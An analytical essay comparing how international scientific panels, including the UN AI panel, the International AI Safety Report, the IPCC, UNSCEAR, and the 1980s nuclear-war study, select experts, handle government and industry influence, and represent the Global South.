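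Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report presents a smoothed consensus and doesn't explain how the members handled minority views, even though the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements. They want the panel to publish what it counts as consensus and to set out competing positions where there is no consensus. Britain had asked for something similar in February. The IPCC's rules already require authors to describe differing views that have significant support, so the intergovernmental panel has the better rule on this point, at least on paper.

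They also say it is unclear whether states can filter the panel's outputs. That worry seems misplaced as far as formal approval goes, since the UN's stated position is that the findings are not subject to its review or approval. Their complaint about the choice of topics is stronger. They find that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of the most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but outsiders can't tell whether the panel ranked the topics by importance or simply wrote about what its best-known members study.

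### Panels with fewer hands on the selection

The UN has another expert panel whose subject is closer to global catastrophic risk. In December 2024 the Assembly's resolution 79/238 created a panel on the effects of nuclear war. By most accounts it has 21 members, whom the Secretary-General appoints directly, so states don't vote on the names. (Both details still need checking against the resolution.)

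If that is how it works, the process has fewer political steps than the AI panel's, and a government that dislikes the list cannot vote against it. But the process then depends heavily on the Secretary-General, who needs the Security Council's recommendation to be appointed. All five states with a veto there have nuclear weapons, and an incumbent who wants a second term might hesitate to appoint a scientist whom one of them strongly opposes. A vote in the Assembly, though awkward, at least makes governments state their objections publicly.

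The International AI Safety Report, which covers general-purpose AI and its risks, relies on one person, its chair, in another way. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023, and the British government invited Bengio to chair it. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024) lists 75 contributing experts, who together had full discretion over the content. Some of them sat on an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The British government's edition, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" for the report and carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of the governments that supported it.

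Under this design, governments nominate people who only advise. According to the British government's list of advisory panel members for the *International AI Safety Report*, their job is to advise the chair on content and promote the findings in their own countries. None of them can block a sentence. This might still secure much of what Bolin wanted from participation, since each country has someone who has followed the work and can explain it at home. Participation is incomplete here too. In July 2025 Australia's entry still read "Awaiting nomination".

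The weakness of this arrangement is that so much depends on the chair. A good chair can settle disputes much faster than a plenary could, but a bad one would be hard to correct. A single government invited the first chair, so other governments could reasonably ask who will choose the next one. Since March 2026, Bengio has also co-chaired the UN panel, whose members elected him. The two assessments may agree because the evidence is clear, but their agreement is less informative because they share a leader.

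### A council of 40 states

In April 2025, while diplomats were still negotiating the UN panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a compromise in which experts would write the reports and a group of states would have limited powers over them.

An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would draft the annual report. None of them could currently work for a government or a company, or earn significant consulting fees from one, though former employees could apply. The Secretary-General would propose the committee's members after an open call. A council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms, would approve the slate and then the report. The council would have three powers over the text:

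- Any single state could add a footnote recording its dissent.
- A two-thirds majority could change the wording.
- The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus, but two thirds would be enough.

Morse and her colleagues expect governments to find a report more relevant, and to publicise it more, if they have some influence over it. They chose voting over the IPCC's consensus rule because AI changes quickly and an annual report can't wait until everyone agrees. Their models are the councils of the UN's civil aviation and nuclear energy agencies, which have 36 and 35 member states.

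The proposal would protect the experts from any single government better than the IPCC's rules do. At an IPCC approval session, one delegation can hold up a sentence until it accepts the wording. Under the proposal, a lone state could only add a footnote, which would leave the text intact and show readers who objected.

The experts would have less protection against states acting together. If all 40 states voted, 27 of them could rewrite a finding over the experts' objection. IPCC authors can in practice refuse a statement they think is false, but the proposal gives the expert committee no such right. The Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, has 134 members, or 69% of the UN, and would hold about 28 seats on a council that mirrored the Assembly. Morse and her colleagues want the leading AI countries on the council, so it might not mirror the Assembly, and the group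 is too varied to agree on most technical findings. But on a subject like technology transfer, a united bloc could plausibly vote through its own wording.

The approval vote creates a second problem, because if the report needs 27 votes to pass, 14 states can block it. They could threaten to do so to get changes to the text without winning a vote on an amendment. The proposal calls the experts' text the "default for adoption", which might mean it stands unless the council changes it. In that case the threat would have no force, but the purpose of the approval vote would be unclear.

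Letting the experts publish their own version, whatever the council decided, would easily fix most of this. The proposal partly does so by having its four working groups release their reports as preliminary drafts before the council votes on the annual report. Readers could then often see where politics had changed the science.

The Assembly did something quite different a few months later, as a comparison with the IPCC shows:

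| | IPCC author teams | UN AI panel | Morse, Trager and Lall's expert committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can put a name forward | Governments, observer organisations, bureau members | Anyone, including governments | Anyone without current government or industry ties |
| Who chooses | Elected bureau | Secretary-General, after review by three UN bodies | Secretary-General |
| States' vote on the names | None | General Assembly, on the whole list | Council of 40 states |
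| States' power over the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary | None | Changes by two thirds, footnotes by any state |

The bodies in the second and third columns both let states vote on the experts, which the IPCC doesn't. So the panel with "independent" in its name gives governments more formal say over who sits on it than the IPCC gives them over its authors. Its independence comes mainly from the arrangement in the last row. Once governments have voted for a list of experts, they can do little to affect the findings, short of ending the panel or declining to reappoint the experts.

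### Independence from industry

Choosing experts independently of governments does not by itself limit the influence of companies. In a field like AI it could increase that influence, because many of the leading experts who don't work for a state work for a company or take money from one. Ressa acknowledged in the June briefing that the members had felt pressure from an industry that funds much of AI research, and that they had to stay vigilant about it.

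At least five of the 40 members work for large companies. The United Nations lists research leaders at Google DeepMind and Meta, the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Salesforce's chief scientist, and Neznamov at Sberbank. Several others have founded smaller firms. The limit of two members per affiliation prevents any one company from filling the panel, but many companies could still hold one seat each.

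The exclusion rule in Morse and her colleagues' proposal would have kept all five off the expert committee. Excluding company staff has a real drawback, because companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't. For that reason, the proposal would still admit up to three people with industry ties to each working group and have a separate industry council comment on drafts. The rule also bars current government employees, but doesn't settle whether that includes professors at state universities. If it does, the rule would shut out most academics in countries where the state runs the universities.

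The alternative to exclusion is disclosure, and Tucker and colleagues describe wide differences in how far panels take it. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. At the IPCC, a standing committee reviews members' disclosure forms, which are confidential. The resolution requires the AI panel's members to declare their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations when the preliminary report came out.

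The European Union raised the same issue at the June briefing. It asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest in practice, given how many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It also wanted safeguards to keep those employers out of the panel's internal discussions.

Disclosure only tells people that a conflict exists. Someone then has to decide what the expert may work on. For example, the panel that issued the brief on the OpenAI incident includes employees of OpenAI's competitors. They may have been the best-informed members, but they also had a commercial interest in how the incident was presented. The panel did not state in its announcement whether they had taken part. Tucker and colleagues recommend a standing committee with rules on recusal, under which members with a conflict stand aside. Recusal is harder for a small panel.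 Forty people across seven working groups is about six per group, so two recusals could remove most of a group's knowledge of a subject.

One member's conflict of interest can matter less in a large author team, but large teams still draw complaints. The best-known dispute concerns IPBES's 2016 assessment of pollinators. Critics objected that its authors included employees of agrochemical companies, when insecticides were among the suspected causes of harm to bees. IPBES reportedly replied that it had chosen them as individual experts and that the mix of authors and the review process would limit the influence of any one interest. (The terms of both the complaint and the reply need confirming at the source.) Governments have a strong role in IPBES, but this evidently doesn't keep company employees off its author teams.

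## The case for academies or national delegations as selectors

After an open call, someone still has to choose from the applicants. The Secretary-General and his officials did this for the UN AI panel. Another option is to ask national academies of science, which regularly judge scientists' work, or to let each state on the panel send a scientist of its own choosing. These two options have nearly opposite aims, because academies are supposed to keep ministries at a distance and national delegations involve them directly. But scientists have produced international assessments under both arrangements, including some on nuclear war and radiation.

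### Academies as judges of scientists

An academy is a society whose members elect new members for their scientific work. They therefore have regular practice at comparing researchers across fields and countries, as a panel's selectors must. An academy also has no departmental policy to defend, and it can nominate a good scientist whom the environment ministry would prefer to leave out.

The best-documented example is the 2010 review of the IPCC. The panel was then in trouble over errors in its Fourth Assessment Report and, as the United Nations summarised it, over doubts about its impartiality towards policy. In March the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which national academies had created to advise governments and international organisations, to review the panel's procedures. According to the council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010),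 it invited science and engineering academies around the world to nominate candidates, and in May its board, made up mostly of academy presidents, appointed a committee of 12.

The chair was Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. The other members included the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe, the chemist Mario Molina, the economist Maureen Cropper, and an official from Malaysia's science ministry. They met three times by July, heard evidence in public sessions and posted a questionnaire online. Twelve outside experts reviewed the draft in August, and two monitors checked how the committee had handled their comments. The report met its deadline of 30 August, and the whole process took less than six months. The academies' board approved both the committee's members and its report, so no government had a vote on either. The committee was willing to recommend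 significant changes, such as having the IPCC elect a small executive committee that included people from outside climate science.

The process was weaker on openness. The council's foreword gives neither the number of nominees nor the criteria for choosing among them, even though the report told the IPCC to be clearer about how it selects participants. The drafts and reviewers' comments stayed confidential, whereas the IPCC publishes its own.

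The academies also chose several people from their own circle. The vice-chair, Roseanne Diab, ran the office of South Africa's academy, and another member, Peter Williams, was vice-president of the Royal Society in London. The presidents of both academies sat on the board that appointed the two. Both monitors were also board members, and one of the outside reviewers was Zillman, an IPCC insider from its early years. Academies clearly have insiders of their own, though these ties don't seem to have made the committee go easy on anyone.

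Selection through academies also did not make the review of the IPCC financially independent of the panel's two parent organisations. One of them, the UN Environment Programme, signed a $950,000 contract for the review. The other, the World Meteorological Organization, also contributed, as did seven governments.

### The nuclear-war study of the 1980s

Academies had earlier taken on a subject much closer to global catastrophic risk, the environmental consequences of nuclear war. The International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation, gave the work to its Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE). *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986) lists the council's members as 66 national academies or equivalent bodies, 20 international unions for particular sciences, and 19 associates.

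SCOPE's *Ecological and Agricultural Effects* traces the study to September 1982, when the council's general assembly called for a report on the effects of nuclear war that would be "unemotional, nonpolitical, authoritative and readily understandable". A steering committee of nine people from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, oversaw the selection and recruitment of about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries. The scientists held workshops in Leningrad, New Delhi, Caracas, Hiroshima and elsewhere. American and Soviet researchers worked together on the volume about the atmosphere. Their governments seem unlikely to have agreed on that team in 1983, and even less likely to have approved its summary line by line.

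The study excluded public policy from the start. It concluded that the indirect effects of a large nuclear war, particularly the climatic effects of smoke, could do more harm worldwide than the explosions, and that countries far from the fighting could face mass starvation. SCOPE claimed a general consensus among the scientists, but not unanimity, and tried to describe the remaining disagreements.

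There is little evidence on its political influence. The URSI's *ad hoc Group on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1990), a resolution by the international union for radio science, states that the findings "have influenced the discussions among nuclear weapon nations". But the union had contributed to the study and gave no examples. *Modelling the nuclear winter*, a conference abstract on the history of the project, reports that US authorities began to criticise the climate modelling in 1985, so the academies' standing didn't prevent official criticism.

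The bigger weakness is that little happened afterwards. SCOPE wanted an international group to reappraise the findings periodically and report to governments and citizens. According to Inter Press Service's *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the UN did a broad study in 1988 and then nothing comparable for almost four decades. The panel it has now appointed is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. National bodies can partly fill such a gap, as the US National Academies did with a 2025 study. Academies can put together a good international team quickly, but the assessment may stop unless somebody has a duty to ask them again.

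### How independent are the academies?

An academy's independence from government depends on the country. Some academies are private societies, though they may take public grants. Others are part of the state, so their nominations are indirectly government nominations. In 2010 one of the InterAcademy Council's two chairs was the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which answers to China's cabinet. The Soviet Academy of Sciences, which hosted a workshop for the nuclear-war study, ran much of the country's research on the state's behalf.

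An academy can also lose its independence. The president of Turkey's academy sat on the council's board in 2010. The following year the Turkish government reportedly gave state bodies the power to appoint most of the academy's members, and many existing members resigned. (This account needs confirming at a primary source.)

If academies from many countries nominate candidates and an international board chooses among them, an academy controlled by its government can leave critics off its list, as a ministry could, but it can't force a loyalist onto the panel. The board's inclusion of the African Academy of Sciences and the academy for the developing world was useful partly because some countries have no academy.

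Scientists' independence from government may also matter less than it appears. Of the six lead authors of the nuclear-war study's physical volume, four worked at American or Australian government research organisations, two of them at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The study still found substantial reason to believe that a major nuclear war could severely disturb the climate. A committee of scientists had overseen the authors' recruitment, which may have helped keep the study independent. Excluding all four because of their employers would have deprived the study of people who knew the subject.

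Academies have a more predictable problem with who their members are. They elect people for a body of work, usually late in a career, and members normally stay for life. So an academy's membership reflects who could build a scientific career some decades ago. The bodies described here give a rough idea of the effect:

- All nine members of the steering committee for the nuclear-war study were men.
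- The InterAcademy Council listed 19 board members in 2010, apart from observers, and one was a woman.
- Its committee to review the IPCC did better, with three women among 12 members.

These are small groups from past decades, so they don't establish what academies would do today. The third case suggests, though, that academies can choose a panel more varied than their own leadership if they look outside it for members.

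Shapiro and Diab both held emeritus titles when they led the review. Retired scientists have little to fear from a ministry or a grant committee, and no appointment rule can provide that kind of independence. But they may have left the laboratory before the techniques under assessment existed, which would matter more for a panel on engineered pathogens than for one on asteroids.

The range of disciplines is the more serious concern for a panel on catastrophic risk. The nuclear-war study had one volume on physical effects and one on ecological and agricultural effects. It did not give a single estimate of the consequences for human societies, partly because no comparable war had ever happened, and it described the subject as a challenge for social scientists. A better-selected panel might not have given one either, because there was so little evidence. But whether societies could recover is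 a central question about any catastrophe, and a federation built mainly on the natural sciences is not an obvious place to find people who study it. An academy-based panel would need to recruit well outside the academies.

### When each state sends its own scientist

By contrast, states hold the seats on the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly created in 1955 to assess research on radiation exposure and its effects. When the Assembly admits a new member, it asks the government to designate one scientist as its representative, with alternates and consultants as needed (UN General Assembly, *Effects of atomic radiation*, 2011). Each government makes that choice alone, whereas in the IPCC a bureau picks among candidates.

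UNSCEAR has a good reputation, even though this sounds like the worst possible design for independence. The United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Text on Effects of Atomic Radiation* reports that in 2018 the International Atomic Energy Agency described the committee as the official international authority on the levels and effects of radiation, and the World Health Organization said that it relied on the committee's data to set norms. Australia has credited the committee's early work with laying the scientific basis for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 2024, Canada told the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, which handles the subject, that UNSCEAR had "continued to garner consensus support" there, the United Nations reports. This praise comes from members and partner agencies, so it should be discounted somewhat, but it is better than most state-run panels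 get.

The strongest reason to use delegations is that governments hold much of the evidence. They or their regulators have dose records for nuclear workers, measurements from accident sites and data on medical exposure. UNSCEAR collects these through global surveys and asks each country to name a contact for them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it asked Japan's representative to act as its coordinator and reference point (United Nations, 2011). An eminent professor chosen by an academy could know all the published research on the accident but not know whom to ask for the unpublished measurements. Bolin's argument about participation applies here too.

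The committee's subject may explain some of its success. The committee handles fairly narrow technical questions, and its scientists decide largely by consensus. Delegations might behave much worse on other questions, such as whether a particular state's weapons laboratory endangered the world.

Even on radiation, the expert who provides the records represents the government whose conduct is at issue. Japan gave UNSCEAR about $640,000 in February 2018, the same year the committee decided to update its report on Fukushima. Campaign groups had earlier asked the committee to revise that report, according to the organisation Human Rights Now. None of this shows that Japan influenced the findings, but a critic could easily suggest that it did.

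Governments have views on the science as well. At the 2018 meeting, India's representative challenged the linear no-threshold model, under which even a very small dose of radiation adds a proportionate risk. He cited a growing body of evidence, including work by Indian scientists. He could be right, but a scientist who sits on the committee as India's representative might find it uncomfortable to argue the opposite.

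### The dispute over UNSCEAR's seats

If states hold the seats, someone has to choose the states. UNSCEAR began with 15 members and had 21 by 2010. Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Ukraine had asked to join by February 2007. They then attended three sessions as observers before the General Assembly admitted them in December 2011.

The United Nations' *Amid 'Renaissance of Nuclear Energy', Users Eager to Evaluate Risk* (2010) explains why this took so long. Pakistan pointed out that UNSCEAR's original 15 members had made up nearly 20% of the UN's membership. By 2010 its 21 members made up about 11%. Pakistan also complained of geographical imbalance. Ukraine said that observers could not contribute properly to discussions or decisions. Ukraine had a strong case, because the Chernobyl accident happened there and UNSCEAR had been assessing it from the beginning. Belarus added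 that one existing member had contributed nothing.

The existing members thought some of the six would be useful but worried about a large increase in membership. They relied on agreement among a fairly small group of scientists, so they suggested inviting outside experts for particular topics instead. India refused to share its seat with another country in its region. Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, wanted more funding before any members were added.

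States also disagreed about whether to judge candidates at all. Canada wanted criteria for a state's ability to contribute. Indonesia warned that deciding who should be in or out could look like politicising a scientific body, and in 2011 Sudan said that the membership proposals could lead to discrimination. Without criteria, the committee could fill up with states that never did any work, but a government that fails a test of scientific competence is unlikely to see the result as purely technical.

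Algeria, Iran, Norway and the United Arab Emirates were next in line. While they waited, the Assembly agreed on a standing procedure, which the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2018) lays out:

1. A state can tell the Secretary-General at any time that it wants to join.
2. Every ten years he sends the Assembly a list of the interested states. The first list came in 2017 and the next is due in 2027.
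3. Each listed state sends a scientist as an observer, who prepares an outline of what the state could contribute.
4. In the fourth year the Assembly decides, after considering the committee's advice. It must also review the costs before any enlargement.

The United States wanted the Assembly to consider the opening principles of the UN Charter when it chose members, arguing that a state's record mattered as well as its experts. The UN's summary of the US speech names no country, but Iran's candidacy is a likely reason for the proposal. India replied that any interested state could already show its potential through a transparent process, and Algeria objected to putting such matters into a technical text. The US amendment lost by 17 votes to 7, with 114 abstentions. The abstainers included most of Europe, so the vote showed only weak support for scientific membership. The UN General Assembly's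 *Effects of atomic radiation* (2021) passed without a vote that December and invited the four states to join, bringing the total to 31.

The procedure is orderly but extremely slow. A state that missed the 2017 list can't expect a seat before about 2031. Because seats belong to states, a dispute over a government's conduct can also keep its scientists from participating fully. An academy or a secretary-general could invite scientists directly.

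### Appointed advisers and the biological weapons talks

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tries to keep states involved without giving them seats. States nominate candidates for its Scientific Advisory Board, and its Director-General appoints the members. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires him to consult the member states, choose people for their expertise and have them serve in their individual capacity. By most accounts there are 25 members, with three-year terms and a limit of two in a row. (The numbers need checking against the board's terms of reference.)

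A state can therefore get its preferred scientist considered, as it can in UNSCEAR, but it can't insist on her appointment. The Director-General can turn down a weak nominee and look for someone in a speciality the board lacks. But most of the organisation's 193 member states have nobody on the board at any given time, and they have to trust the Director-General to choose well on their behalf.

Serving in an "individual capacity" can mean different things. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Possible establishment of an ad hoc panel of experts* (2009) compares three committees whose members all serve in that capacity. Members of the Committee for Development Policy must resign if they join their government's service, while members of the committees on tax and public administration can stay even if they work for their governments. The looser rule makes some sense for tax, because people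 who run tax systems know things that professors don't. Anyone who designs a panel should write down which rule applies.

States have been arguing over a similar choice under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no scientific advisory board. In December 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the treaty, partly by designing a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. The choice is between an open-ended body, to which all of the nearly 190 member states could send experts, and a limited one with perhaps a few dozen experts and some balance between regions.

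The open-ended version avoids any fight over seats, and no state can complain that others shut it out, but it would probably be unwieldy. More than 150 scientists from 27 member states and four observer states attended UNSCEAR's 2018 session, or nearly five per state. At that rate, even half of the biological convention's members would send more than 450 people. The richest states would also find it easiest to send specialists every year, so they would have more influence despite formal equality. A limited body would be small enough to draft a report, but someone would have to choose its members. That is especially hard for biological weapons, because states accuse one another of running secret programmes and might suspect an expert of working for one.

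By most accounts, negotiators have tried to combine a small group that does the detailed work with a wider one open to all states. The working group, which needs consensus, failed to agree on a package in December 2024, and states were still negotiating in August 2025. (These dates, and anything the talks settled in late 2025 or 2026, need checking in the working group's own reports.) The OPCW's arrangement looks more practical if states can accept an official appointing the members.

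The table compares these models with the IPCC and the UN AI panel. The power to remove members is the least documented, so "presumably" marks an inference from who appoints them.

| | Who nominates | Who chooses | Whom the expert speaks for | Who can remove the expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPCC authors | Governments, observer organisations, bureau members | Working group bureau | Herself | Presumably the bureau |
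| UN AI panel | Anyone, including governments | Secretary-General, then a General Assembly vote on the whole list | Herself | No single state; the Assembly can decline to reappoint her |
| InterAcademy Council review | Science and engineering academies | Board made up mostly of academy presidents | Herself | Presumably the board |
| Nuclear-war study of the 1980s | No formal nominations described | Recruitment under a steering committee of scientists | Herself | Presumably the steering committee |
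| UNSCEAR | The member state | The same state | Formally, her state | Presumably her state |
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Member states | Director-General | Herself | Presumably the Director-General |
| UN Committee for Development Policy | Governments or the Secretary-General | Economic and Social Council approves or notes the names | Herself | She must leave if she joins her government's service |

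## The case for guaranteed seats for the Global South

A rule can reserve seats on a panel for particular parts of the world, whoever chooses the experts. IPBES has one of the stricter rules. By most accounts, its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which selects the experts who write its assessments, has 25 members, five from each of the UN's five regions. (The numbers need checking against the IPBES rules of procedure.) Three of those regions, Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, are made up mostly of developing countries. Together they hold 15 of the 25 seats, however many good candidates the other two regions put forward.

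That guarantee covers the people who select the authors, but not the authors. For the expert groups that write its reports, IPBES only aims at regional balance. Its 2019 global assessment reportedly had about 145 authors from 50 countries. (Their split by region needs taking from the secretariat's own papers.)

The IPCC also favours aims over quotas. In *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023), Ko Barrett, then an IPCC vice-chair, says the panel has no quota for nationality or gender because its bureau must first secure the necessary expertise. The IPCC comes closest to a guarantee in its leadership, where each working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

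### Fairness, knowledge and acceptance

People defend guaranteed seats on three different grounds, and each supports a different kind of seat.

The fairness argument is that people whom a danger would harm should help describe it. The small island states of Oceania, for example, are badly exposed to rising seas, yet *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) found that they were the most severely under-represented group in the IPCC's first four assessments. But IPCC authors take part as experts and don't speak for their compatriots. An oceanographer from Fiji may have more in common with an oceanographer from France than with a Fijian fisherman. So fairness seems a better reason to guarantee seats on the bodies that choose a panel's topics or authors than on every chapter team.

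It also matters which countries fill the seats, because a guarantee for "developing countries" as a bloc could be met largely from Brazil and China. In *Part II* of De Pryck and Hulme (2022), a book on the IPCC, the sociologist Adam Standring finds that countries the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income supplied only 14% of authors in the latest completed cycle. Roughly half of the world's people live in those countries.

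The knowledge argument is that a panel without southern scientists misses evidence and asks the wrong questions. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the IPCC's physical science group, told Tandon that a more diverse team is less likely to overlook the research literature of particular regions, and that this applies even to the physics of climate. Methane from rice fields is the standard example. By most accounts, early international estimates for India were several times higher than what Indian scientists found when they measured the fields in 1991. (The figures need checking in the original papers.)

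However, the Indian scientists corrected the estimate by taking measurements. A seat on a panel can get such evidence noticed but can't produce it. Milind Kandlikar and Ambuj Sagar argued in the late 1990s, writing about India, that a country with little climate research of its own depends on questions and methods from the north. (This summary of their argument needs checking too.) If they are right, the shortage starts well before anyone nominates an author.

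Some of the missing knowledge isn't in journals. The research institute IIED (2026) compared how the IPCC and IPBES treat Indigenous knowledge, and found that IPBES had built it into its procedures from the start, through a framework that recognises several knowledge systems as legitimate. The IPCC still faces significant barriers to using Indigenous knowledge. This difference comes from rules about what counts as evidence, so more seats for university scientists wouldn't remove it.

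The third argument is that states distrust findings made without them, which was Bolin's point about participation. An IPCC insider quoted in *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (Standring and Lidskog, 2021) said that six well-chosen white European men could write a very good climate report, but it would have "a fraction of the impact". Standring also cites work by the political scientist Frank Biermann and by Myanna Lahsen in which participants from the Global South criticised global assessments for imposing a Western view of the problem.

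This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody has published the six men's report. Seats may well be necessary for trust, but they are clearly not sufficient, because acceptance hasn't simply risen with their number. The share of IPCC authors from developing countries has grown in each of the last two cycles. Yet at the January 2024 plenary in Istanbul, many developing countries still called for more participation and information from the Global South, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *IPCC Must Include More Global South Scientists, Indigenous and Traditional Knowledge Holders*. Some of them have since objected that the timetable for the Seventh Assessment leaves their scientists too little time.

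### From 11% to about half

The Global South was very poorly represented in the IPCC's early assessments. Ho-Lem and colleagues counted 4,394 authorships in the four assessments from 1990 to 2007. About three quarters came from Europe and North America, and 45% of the world's countries had never had an author. None of those countries was in Annex I of the climate convention, which lists industrialised countries and former communist countries in transition to market economies.

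In the same study, income per head, population, university education and speaking English all had statistically significant effects on how many authors a country had. Outside Annex I, English-speaking countries had 2.5 times the participation of non-English-speaking ones. Asian and South American countries had fewer authors than their demographic and economic data would predict, and African countries had more. So Africa's low numbers in that period reflect its poverty and small research base more than any unusual neglect by the selectors.

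The numbers have improved a lot since then, though by how much depends on who counts and how:

| | First Assessment (1990) | Fifth (2013–14) | Sixth (2021–23) | Seventh (from 2028) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From developing or transition economies (IPCC's count) | – | 37% | 44% | 51% |
| Working in the Global South (Tandon's count) | 11% | – | 38% | 42% |
| Women | Under 10% | – | 33% | 46% |

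The IPCC can therefore truthfully say that just over half of its new authors and review editors come from developing countries and economies in transition. Tandon can also truthfully say that 42% work in the Global South, which she defines as Asia without Japan, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. Most of the gap seems to come from people who have moved. Half of the authors are citizens of southern countries, so around 50 more hold a southern passport than work at a southern institution. Of the 29 Indian citizens, for example, nine work outside India. (The IPCC's category also includes some eastern European countries.)

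The rise from 38% to 42% probably understates the change, because Tandon's earlier analysis defined the Global South to include Japan.

Within these totals, representation also varies widely by region and working group. Europe has more than 200 authors in the Seventh Assessment, compared with around 80 for South America and around 70 for Africa. The physical science group has the lowest share of southern authors, as in earlier cycles. The impacts group has the highest share this time, but in the past the mitigation group often did.

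Women's share of IPCC authors has grown more than southern scientists' share. The first physical science report, in 1990, had no female authors. In the Seventh Assessment, women are a slight majority of the authors on impacts. The IPCC adopted a gender policy in February 2020 and set up a team to monitor progress, according to E&E News' *IPCC aims to elevate women's voices in climate science*. The policy may have helped, but women's share had already been rising for decades.

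### What a seat doesn't give

Every member state has a seat in the IPCC's plenary, which makes it the purest case of guaranteed seats. Hughes recorded who spoke at a 2010 session in Busan, South Korea. Ten countries made 64% of the interventions, and Saudi Arabia was the only developing country among them, she writes in her chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's book. A long-time observer told her that some delegates had "come for the shopping". Hughes thinks such remarks overlook how much staff time and money a government needs to prepare a delegate to contribute usefully.

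Where authors trained creates a version of the same problem. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, a study by Esteve Corbera and three colleagues, traced the careers of the people who wrote about mitigation for the Fifth Assessment. As Corbera explains in *Who writes international climate change reports?*, most of the influence in their training came from the United States and Britain, although the formal list of countries looked more varied. If the purpose of a seat is to bring in different knowledge, nationality is a poor guide to who will provide it, although a Kenyan with a doctorate from London may disagree with everything she learned there.

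Influence also depends on whom an author already knows. The same research found that, among about 270 mitigation authors, a core of 20 to 30 worked together constantly. CIPS's *Whose Views?* describes them as mostly continental Europeans who collaborate on large modelling exercises. Of the 20 most closely connected authors, 85% had worked on at least one earlier assessment and half had worked on three or more, so a newcomer from Dhaka joins discussions that began fifteen years earlier.

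Chapter leaders have more control over their chapters than other authors do, and the makeup of this group has changed more slowly. Standring and Lidskog found that senior authors only partly reflect the growing diversity of the author teams. In most reports since the Fourth Assessment, women have held a smaller share of coordinating lead author posts than of lead author posts.

Contributors also face barriers to doing the work. Tandon summarises a survey by the IPCC's task group on gender, which went to 1,520 contributors and received 533 replies. The most common barrier was lack of time, reported by 55%. Nearly a third had trouble accessing computers or research materials, and as many lacked adequate financial support from their home country. Only 65% agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. Just 9% of the replies came from Africa, so the survey mostly records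 the views of people for whom the IPCC works relatively well.

Interviews help to explain those figures:

- *English.* The IPCC works in English. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst and Sixth Assessment author, said that authors may in principle cite research in any UN language but that in practice nearly all of it is in English.
- *Journals.* Saheb thought access to papers was the biggest barrier for southern authors. Rich universities pay for subscriptions, and she found the access that the IPCC arranges through the UN Environment Programme very complicated to use.
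- *Unpaid time.* Authors volunteer, usually on top of a full-time job. One Brazilian author estimated that a 200-page report could attract 1,000 pages of comments, each of which needs an answer. Debra Roberts, who co-chaired the impacts group, noticed that authors under the most pressure and with the fewest resources dropped off during the long sixth cycle.
- *Manners.* In some cultures it is rude to speak before the chair invites you, while Americans and Europeans tend to jump in.

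The IPCC pays for most southern authors to travel, so airfares may be a smaller problem than outsiders assume. Visas aren't among the survey's top six barriers, but an author who is refused one misses the meeting even if the trip is funded. Online meetings avoid the need for visas, but Eco-Business' *Climate science struggles with ‘blind spots’ in developing nations* notes that patchy internet connections then exclude some of the same people.

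Deadlines make all of this worse. Some of the loudest people in the room told one of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees that they felt they had to push things through because the issue was so urgent and the schedule so short. The same interviewee said that women were silenced, and so were men from the Global South who weren't native English speakers. In the survey, 39% of women and 5% of men said others had ignored them because of their gender, and 8% of women reported sexual harassment. Standring concludes that the barriers are highest for women from the Global South.

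Sixth Assessment authors have started to publish accounts of their experience. *Adverse Climate* collects personal narratives of how systemic barriers limited the participation of southern authors, people of colour and others. Caretta and Maharaj (2024) state their conclusion in their title, *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*. People with a bad experience are more likely to write about it, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is. The 18 insiders interviewed for *Expert Advice and Global Environmental Governance* (2025) were mostly positive about their time in the IPCC, but 14 of them came from Europe or North America.

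### Scholarships, assistants and fellows

The IPCC has known about most of these barriers since 1990, when a special committee on developing countries listed poor information and communication, too few people, weak institutions and lack of money. The committee ended with the first assessment cycle. The IPCC's formal mandate has never included capacity building, which means developing the ability of people and institutions to do this work.

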